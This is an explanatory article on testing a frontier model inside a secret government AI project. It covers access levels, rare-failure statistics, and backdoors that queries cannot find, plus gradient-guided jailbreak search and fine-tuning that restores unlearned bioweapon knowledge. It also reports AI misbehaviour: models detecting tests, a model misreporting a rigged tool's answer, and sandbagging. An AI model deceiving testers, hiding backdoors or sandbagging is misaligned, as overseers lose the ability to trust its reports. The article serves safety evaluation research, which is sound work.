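# Internal safety evaluation under restricted model access in a secret AI project

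## What would a secret AI project withhold, and from whom?

A secret AI project is an effort by a state, or by a company working for one, to build an advanced AI model while concealing the model and most facts about how it was made. Safety evaluation means finding out what a model can do, how it could cause harm, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. When a company sells its models, customers, academics and government institutes do part of this work in public after release, and a few of them get access earlier. A secret project's own staff do nearly all the testing, and its security officers decide what each of them may look at.

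Nobody has studied a secret AI project from the inside, so the evidence on how secrecy affects testing is indirect. It comes from experiments on ordinary models, reports from commercial laboratories, and tests that governments have run in private.

### Weights, checkpoints, data and logs

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next word. The program then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would have improved the prediction. This list of directions is called the gradient. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with more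 text for weeks or months.

A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training. They fit on a few storage drives, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owners seeing and train it further. Security officers usually worry about the weights first.

Long training runs can crash, so engineers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model from one point in training. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. Testers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appears.

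The training data are the text, code and images the model learns from. Later stages of training add example conversations, people's ratings of the model's answers, and practice tasks scored by a program. Someone who has the weights cannot recover the training data from them, apart from passages that the model reproduces. Logs are records of training runs, test runs and the staff's daily use of the model, including transcripts of what the model wrote and did.

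Another item is a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. They normally vanish afterwards, but anyone who has the weights can compute them again for any input.

### Who uses them

An evaluator writes tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, has the model attempt each one many times, and reports how often it succeeds. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on a small set of examples, to bring out an ability that it does not show when prompted normally. Checkpoints let the evaluator chart how the ability grew during training, and the training data let the evaluator check whether the model had already seen the test questions. The evaluator also needs the transcripts to see how the model got its score, because a model can pass a badly built test by cheating.

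A red-teamer tries to make the model fail, for instance by looking for a wording that gets it to drop its refusals or a rare phrase that triggers odd behaviour. Red-teamers can do this by writing and testing prompts by hand. If they have the weights, they can also use gradients, as in training, to look for the change to an input that would push the model closest to misbehaving. Data and logs help them decide what to try. Developers can also use the failures that red-teamers find to train the model to do better.

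Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, so they need its weights or an interface that returns internal values. A typical tool is the probe, a simple classifier. The researcher records activations while the model gives answers known to be true or false, trains the probe to tell the two apart, and then applies it to answers whose honesty is unknown. Checkpoints help show when an internal pattern formed, the training data may explain why, and the logs supply real situations to replay.

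In small teams, one person may do all of these jobs. They are still worth considering separately because restricting access harms each one differently.

### Types of access

How much of this work a tester can do depends on what the tester can reach. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the possibilities into types, taking some of the names from software testing:

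- Black-box access: the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the tester also gets some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- White-box access: the tester has the weights, activations and gradients, and may train the model further.
- De facto white-box access: the tester can run any analysis, but only through a controlled interface that does not let the weights out.
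- Outside-the-box access: the tester gets information about how developers made the model and how people use it, such as data, code, documents, logs and the results of internal tests.

They then marked which type of access makes each testing method possible. Here is a condensed version of the result, with similar methods merged.

| Method | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
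|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets; attacks by hand, by trial and error, or carried over from another model | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output-word probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks on the activations; interpretability | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of data, source code and training method; follow-up tests aimed by such information | no | no | no | no | yes |
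| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

The two white-box columns differ only in the row for copying weights. A project that fears theft could therefore, in principle, let its staff run all of these methods without letting anyone take a copy of the model. A later part covers how well this works in practice, which depends on engineering and security.

The last column is independent of the others. Access to the weights does not give a tester the training data or method, and someone who has read every document about the model may still have no way to query it. A project could give a team the full weights and truthfully call this white-box access without telling the team what it trained the model on.

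The table simplifies in a few places. Grey-box access varies, and Casper and colleagues include activations in their definition of it, although their table uses word probabilities as the common example. An interface that returned activations but no gradients would let a researcher run probes, which the grey-box column rules out. Checkpoints have no row, and they fit two columns because they are both weights and evidence about how the model was developed. A "yes" means only that a tester can run the method, not that it will find anything.

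Casper and colleagues had outside auditors in mind, and they based their argument on a review of published techniques, not an experiment with a working audit team. Their scheme can safely be extended to employees as far as the techniques go, since a gradient-guided attack needs gradients whoever runs it. The extension is less certain for the outside-the-box column, because employees learn a great deal from colleagues and meetings without formal access, although need-to-know rules exist to prevent this.

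### Keeping outsiders out, and keeping insiders apart

Most of the public argument over access concerns outsiders, whom a secret project would exclude almost entirely. Casper and colleagues found that, as of early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly been given black-box access and some general documentation, while developers did most evaluation in-house and disclosed the results selectively. They also report that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

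In government secrecy, insiders do not necessarily have everything they need. A clearance means that officials have looked into someone's background and decided to trust them with secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what their own work requires. Large secret programmes build this rule into their structure by dividing their information into compartments, each closed to cleared people in the others. Even someone with the highest clearance may therefore be refused access to information in another compartment.

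The reasoning behind this is sound enough. A spy or a careless employee can give away only what they have seen, and insiders are a risk. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that in October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with planting a covert recorder in an executive conference room at the company. The charge is an allegation, and Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, cited the case without saying that a state was behind it. The alleged target was executives' conversations about research, product plans and dealings with government. Having fewer people in the room helps protect such conversations, while locking up the weights does not.

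AI makes compartments harder to maintain because a model can carry information across them. *Πεντάγωνο*, myportal.gr's Greek summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a warning from Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, that a model trained on classified material could disclose something like an agent's name to military users who lack the clearance for it. It could disclose the same kind of information to testers. If the training data come from a dozen secret sources, anyone who can question the model freely might be able to extract information from all of them, so a strict security officer has a reason to ration even black-box access among people who already hold clearances.

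*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches how the United States might run a single government programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with specialists and takes no position on whether the country should run such a programme. In her design, the safety team has a sub-team for each line of research, and the sub-teams meet regularly to discuss results. Technical staff report to the project's leadership, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team that is separate from the people who manage the risks. They report at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, the American system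 for urgent intelligence messages, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

Nearly all of these channels carry conclusions up from the people who work with the model to the people who decide about it, so they depend on someone at the bottom being able to reach those conclusions. Compartments interfere with that by keeping apart the facts a tester would need to combine. In her design, a strict need-to-know rule would first threaten the regular meetings between sub-teams. Her audit and risk-monitoring teams might still put the facts together if their members were cleared for every compartment and had time to read what each produced.

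### How things stand in late 2026

No state is publicly known to be secretly training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. This is weak evidence that none is doing so, since the public wouldn't know about a well-hidden project.

States do use such models in secret. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models in its classified systems and on unclassified tools. As of May 2026, the approved suppliers for classified systems were xAI, Google and six other technology companies, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's brief for Congress. In these arrangements the companies build the models and the state is a customer. Washington also reviews some companies' new models before release, under a testing framework that it still had not published in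 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The closest thing to secret training is a Pentagon plan from the same year. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would place a copy of a model in an accredited data centre and train it on classified material, which might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The data would still belong to the Pentagon, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The plan is small compared with a project that builds a frontier model from scratch, but it already separates the engineers who built the model and know how it works from the officials who own the training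 data, which the engineers would mostly not see.

There is mainly conjecture about China. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, who says that China operates models that are not public and that outsiders therefore have "limited visibility into their true capabilities". American companies also operate non-public models whose capabilities outsiders can't fully see, so his statement does not amount to a report of a secret state project. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, imagines a Chinese frontier model that stays inside laboratories and ministries, but as one of three openly fictional scenarios.

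Commercial laboratories have come to partly resemble secret projects without anyone ordering it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article from November, that both companies hold unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sell. Her more than two dozen sources also described a debate over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. The sources are anonymous and the report doesn't include an estimate of the gap, so readers can't tell whether the public is months behind or more. Mills gives some visible support for the claim, noting that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI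 models.

If the sources are right, the best models in the world already have no outside users, and their makers' employees are nearly the only people who can find out what is wrong with them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal also makes the conditions under which those employees work much more important than they were when models were soon released.

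### Forty testers in three compartments

No real project is open to inspection, so this section uses an invented one. Suppose a government is training a frontier model in secret and has cleared forty people to test it. That number is consistent with a prediction by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that oversight of such a project could fall to a few dozen people. Security officers divide the forty as follows.

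- Ten work in the data compartment. They search and filter the training data, and they never touch the model.
- Ten work in the training compartment, among them the interpretability researchers. They have the weights, the checkpoints, the logs of the training runs, and the transcripts of the project's engineers using the model in their daily work.
- Twenty work in the testing compartment, as evaluators and red-teamers. They have black-box access to the finished model and keep the transcripts of their own tests.

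Each compartment sends written findings to the project's director. A tester who needs anything from another compartment files a request, which a security officer may refuse.

Forty people make 780 possible pairs, of which 280 are within a single compartment (45 in each of the two small ones and 190 in the large one). People in the other 500 pairs, nearly two thirds of the total, need permission to discuss their work with each other.

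Suppose an evaluator finds that the model solves 45 of 50 hard computer security problems, far more than anyone expected. The model may be that good. The problems, or close copies of them, may also have been in the training data, and Casper and colleagues give this kind of contamination as one reason auditors need to see the data. Or training may have rewarded a trick that fools the scoring program. The data compartment's staff could check for copies with a simple search, but they would need the 50 problems. Evaluators are reluctant to share a secret test with people who handle training data, because the test becomes worthless if it gets into the data. The training compartment's staff could look for the trick in their logs if somebody told them what to look for. The evaluator can't run either check, and may well report the model as a dangerous hacker or, just as easily, explain the score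 away.

Information can also fail to reach the testers. A member of the data compartment finds several thousand documents that describe in detail how laboratories test AI models for safety. This matters if the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test. Only the twenty people in the testing compartment could check that. The finding goes to the director in a monthly summary, and the testers hear of it only if the director thinks to tell them.

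## What can testers learn by querying the model alone?

In the invented project, the twenty people in the testing compartment can enter any prompt and read the model's response. This access is useful because their prompts reach the same system that the project's engineers and officials use, including its refusals, its filters and any standing instructions from its operators. If the system will give a stranger the contents of someone's mailbox, the testers can see this happen without knowing how the engineers trained it.

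Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query the model. They compare four things an auditor might receive: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Engineers who start from the same data can produce many different models, because the result also depends on the random starting weights and many other settings. The same procedure or architecture can also lead to many different models. Without access to the finished model, an auditor can form suspicions about how it behaves but can't check them.

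Black-box testing also lets testers try situations that have not come up yet, before anyone relies on the model. The same test works on the next model even if the architecture has changed, so a project can compare successive models. However, current language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so they may behave differently when tested. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that an AI system is guaranteed to behave in an audit as it would in practice, unlike a firm's human recruiters, who could rate applicants more fairly while the auditor is watching.

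The paper's main example is a New York City law that makes employers commission a yearly bias audit of hiring software. Its case for black-box access rests partly on such settings, where auditors face many products from many companies, each with trade secrets to protect. A secret project has one main model, and its testers already hold clearances, so those reasons for stopping at black-box access are weaker there.

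Cen and Alur also accept that queries are not always enough. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. An auditor can't learn from queries alone what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking program gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which spread angry and misleading posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, but an auditor who had read the ranking formula could have questioned it earlier. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and they differ from Cen and Alur mainly over how often auditors need more.

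### How many queries a rare failure takes

Suppose the model fails on a randomly chosen query with probability *p*. It behaves properly on that query with probability 1 − *p*, and on *N* independent queries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that the testers see at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each query independently triggers a failure with probability *p*, testers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* queries when (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05. Solving for *N* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 queries, testers would need about 300,000 queries.

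| Queries in the test | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries would therefore fail about 100 times in 10 million uses. A secret project can reach 10 million uses without any customers. A thousand staff making fifty requests each working day would get there in 200 days, and programs that call the model automatically would get there sooner.

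A test of 10,000 queries would thus probably find nothing wrong with a model that went on to fail a hundred times. By the same formula, testers who see no failures in *N* queries can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After 10,000 queries without a failure, that limit is 3 in 10,000, and a model just under it would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million uses.

The conclusion the project should draw from clean test results depends on what it presumed beforehand. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical method in which one side has to produce enough evidence to overturn a presumption. If the project presumes that its model is safe, 10,000 queries without a failure don't overturn that presumption. It could instead presume that the model fails at least once in 100,000 queries and require the testers to show otherwise. A model that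 failed exactly that often would get through 10,000 queries without a failure about 90% of the time, so that result would be little evidence against the presumption. The testers would need about 300,000 queries without a failure to overturn it.

The formula also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. Twenty people each reading 200 answers a day would need 75 working days to read 300,000. A project would probably use another model to grade the answers, and if that model caught only half the failures, the testers would need twice as many queries. When each query is a task that takes the model hours of work with real software, 300,000 runs may be infeasible.

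### Why real tests are not random draws

The calculation assumes that test queries are a random sample of real use, but red-teamers choose prompts that they expect to cause failures. If the model fails on those prompts a hundred times as often, 3,000 of them are about as likely to reveal a failure as 300,000 random queries. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for failures that testers have thought to look for.

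Test results can make a model look safer than it is if the tests leave out the conditions that trigger a failure. For example, if a model misbehaves only in conversations that have run for several days and every test conversation is short, the probability of failure within the test is zero, and no number of queries will reveal the problem.

Even the failure probability of a single request is hard to estimate, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful response to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The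 figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to trick the model being tested, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully less than once in a million tries, but about one time in five when the request was reworded. A tester who tries one wording once therefore learns very little about how the model handles that request.

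Hand-picked prompts are also a poor guide to how often a failure will occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the earlier model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones, using about 1.3 million conversations across four models.

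For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the right direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance. But for one model, GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, mostly because little changed. In the method's worst miss, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

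The method can also detect only failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Red-teamers are still needed to find rarer ones.

To use this method, a project needs recorded conversations. A secret project has no public users, but its staff's sessions could serve. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding assistant. In the invented project, the training compartment holds those records, so the testers would have to ask for them. Public data is a possible substitute, but replaying an open collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Old public chats would probably resemble classified work much less than they resemble ordinary chats.

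### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both draw a refusal in a test even though one has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance.

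Jones and colleagues found that the worst prompts follow a pattern. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of *n* prompts will have. For large *n*, they found that

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*c*),

where *C* and *c* are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest-scoring prompts in the sample. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm by the same factor.

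Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the model fails on the worst prompt in 100 with probability 10^−6 and on the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The model would then fail on that last prompt about once in every 60 attempts, although the testers may not have seen a single failure.

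To get the overall risk, a tester combines the prompts' separate probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, in a more general version of the sampling formula:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no individual prompt is dangerous by itself.

The researchers tested the method on models made by Anthropic, where most of them worked. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions, made forecasts from a small part of them, and compared the forecasts with results from the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

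A forecast that is off by a factor of ten either way is still useful to testers who would otherwise know only that the test found no problems. But the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and in real tests they don't. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they never checked forecasts for more than about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled.

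Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the same forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about sixty times too low. They show that the forecast is too low when the worst scores rise faster than the fitted line, or when real use includes a rare kind of input that the sample lacks. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

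Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model further until its worst cases become predictable from a sample. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The training requires access to the weights and changes the model somewhat.

Angell and colleagues also need the weights. They alter a model's activations to produce a version that misbehaves often, sample answers from it, and then correct for how much more likely the altered version was to give each answer than the original. With 500 samples they can estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary queries would have about a 5% chance of showing at least one such failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered but uses its internal values to decide which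 partial answers to continue. People who can only send queries therefore can't use much of the progress made on rare failures since 2025.

### Backdoors that no query can find

Testers who sample the right kind of input can expect to find a rare failure by chance if they make enough queries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that somebody who controls a model's training can plant a flaw that testers can't expect to find this way. The flaw is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when the input carries a secret signal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's checks, but the firm keeps a key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it.

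"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves, roughly, that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying the model. Such a tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. Seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help the tester make new ones.

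The result rests on several assumptions:

- One-way functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.
- The tester has limited computing power. The theorem does not rule out a search that would take longer than the age of the universe.
- The trainer is malicious and builds the backdoor on purpose. The theorem has no bearing on flaws that arise by accident.
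- The model is a classifier, meaning that it sorts inputs into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse".

The argument about classifiers plausibly applies to language models too, because they write text one word at a time, and choosing each word from a fixed list is a kind of classification. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the query result as applying to any model. But the paper proves only that such a backdoor is possible, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one.

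Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide their general backdoor from someone reading the model's code, although even that reader could not work out an input that triggers it. They did construct backdoors that stay hidden from testers with full access, including the weights, but only in simple networks with one layer of randomly chosen weights. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), nobody tested those on a real architecture, and the later extension to language models depends on a form of cryptography that is still impractical.

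Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a bad answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that these backdoors can't have the same protection as cryptographic ones. If training can teach a model a rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, then a defender can learn the rule from the same number of examples by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs the weights and a supply of known triggers, and a tester with black-box access starts with neither. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

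In the invented project, only the ten people in the training compartment could insert a backdoor into the weights or examine the weights for one. The twenty testers could not rule out a backdoor by querying the model, however long they continued.

### What the finished product leaves out

Black-box access can mean access to only the finished chat product or to raw text completion. In the chat product, testers send a message and read a reply. The product puts the message into a fixed template, and the model continues that text. With raw text completion, a tester can also write the opening of the model's answer and see how the model continues it. For one measurement, Jones and colleagues gave the model the first words of a dangerous answer and recorded the probability that the crucial word came next. If a chat product refuses in its first sentence, its testers can't tell whether the model lacks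 the knowledge or is declining to share it.

That measurement also needed output probabilities. If a model gives a particular harmful sentence with probability 1 in 100,000, a tester who can see the probabilities can get this figure by running the model once, while a tester who sees only replies needs about 300,000 of them. But the probability covers only one wording, and the same instructions can be worded in many ways. To catch every wording, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least a million answers, 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries.

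Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Testers need it to find out how much the model could help someone with bad intentions, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to help. The helpful-only version is also good for writing tests. Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude write their 100,000 queries for each substance, which the public version would presumably have refused to do.

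Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and outsiders usually don't see it in full. This seems to matter less than one might expect for counting ordinary misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. They expect hidden reasoning to matter more for some kinds of misbehaviour, especially deception, where the answer can look fine and only the reasoning reveals the problem.

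A project could provide all of this through the interface that its testers already use. Security officers would have good reason to hesitate over the helpful-only version, since anyone allowed to query it could ask for dangerous instructions. But a thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away, so testers would learn little from the finished product about what the thief could do with the model. They need both versions, because they can't use the helpful-only model to check whether the safeguards work in everyday use.

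## What does access to the weights add?

Unlike the twenty testers, the ten people in the invented project's training compartment can read the model's activations, use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, and train it further to find out what it can do.

### Reading activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A probe turns these lists into a score for one property, such as deception.

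Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built deception probes by telling a model to play either an honest or a dishonest character, adding a true or false statement, and recording the activations. They then trained each probe to find a direction that separates the honest cases from the dishonest ones. The direction is a list of numbers, *w*, with one number for each activation at a single token.

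Using a finished probe takes three steps, which *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sets out for a probe that detects whether a prompt looks like a test:

1. Run the model on the text once and save the activations *h*ₜ of each token *t* at a chosen layer.
2. For each token, multiply every activation by the matching number in *w* and add up the products. This gives *w* · *h*ₜ.
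3. Average over all *T* tokens: score = (1/*T*) Σ *w* · *h*ₜ.

Researchers test a probe on new texts whose labels they know. A common measure is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They repeat the test for every layer, since a property may show up clearly in some layers and barely in others. The probe's score has no natural threshold, so testers have to decide what counts as high, usually by comparing it with scores on ordinary conversations.

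A probe finds only properties for which somebody has collected examples, but a sparse autoencoder can find things that nobody thought to look for. This separate network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by reading the texts in which it is most active. One feature that Taylor and colleagues examined was active when an assistant admitted that it might be wrong. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4b*, Anthropic used features to monitor the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A program sampled training transcripts, picked out those with unusually high activity in features for deception, cheating or distress, and grouped them for review. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of work to train for each model, and they leave some concepts out.

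A newer method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. The first receives an activation and describes it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards close reconstructions, so the descriptions have to carry information from the activation.

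One of their cases shows what this adds to a transcript. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The transcript doesn't show whether the model overlooked the tool's result or deliberately hid it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure. They mentioned deception only at the misreported answer and not in the tokens before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported the first part of this account.

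The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. Researchers can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was inferring.

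### Following the gradient to a failure

A red-teamer who can only query the model has to guess which wording will make it misbehave. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all.

With access to the weights, a tester can compute gradients. Training uses them to adjust the weights, but a tester can hold the weights fixed and use gradients to estimate how to change the input. Suppose a tester wants to know whether some sequence of 20 tokens, added to a request, would get the model to stop refusing it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2.6 million ways to replace one of the 20. Without gradients, the tester would have to try these replacements one by one or guess. A single gradient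 calculation gives a rough ranking of all of them, so a search program can try the most promising ones, keep the best, and repeat.

If testers search for an input that causes a failure and find one, anyone can verify it. If they find nothing, the model may still fail on an input that the search missed. Testers with the weights can also search for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave. This often reveals more, but the change may not correspond to any text that a user could type.

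### Fine-tuning a hidden ability into view

Fine-tuning can show whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't display it. If its test score jumps after training too brief to teach the subject, the model probably had the ability already.

Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each had undergone one of eight kinds of "unlearning", training meant here to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five methods that changed only the prompt, two of them guided by gradients, and six that tampered with the activations or weights. They measured the result with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for the original model and three kinds of unlearning.

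| Model | Test score | After the best prompt method | After the best tampering method | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester limited to prompts, even prompts found with gradients, would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked. Fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 adjustments of the weights recovered most of the lost score. For six of the eight kinds of unlearning, a single adjustment raised the score by more than 25 points. The recovered scores stopped at about the original model's level, which suggests that fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge and taught little new. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but it left the model barely able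 to converse.

The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied a private prompt method that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A project could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what a better future prompt might draw out. Tampering results modestly improved predictions of how well the prompt methods would do, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

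The estimate may be too cautious for a model whose weights stay secure, since an ability that appears only after fine-tuning may never appear in use. It is about right for a stolen model, because the thief can fine-tune it too. Che and colleagues also tested nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether tampering results could predict prompt results. All of their models derive from one small model, and others may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined tampering methods and defences in one toolkit that measures how harmful a model becomes and how useful it remains, so that groups can compare their results.

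### Two sandbaggers among five models

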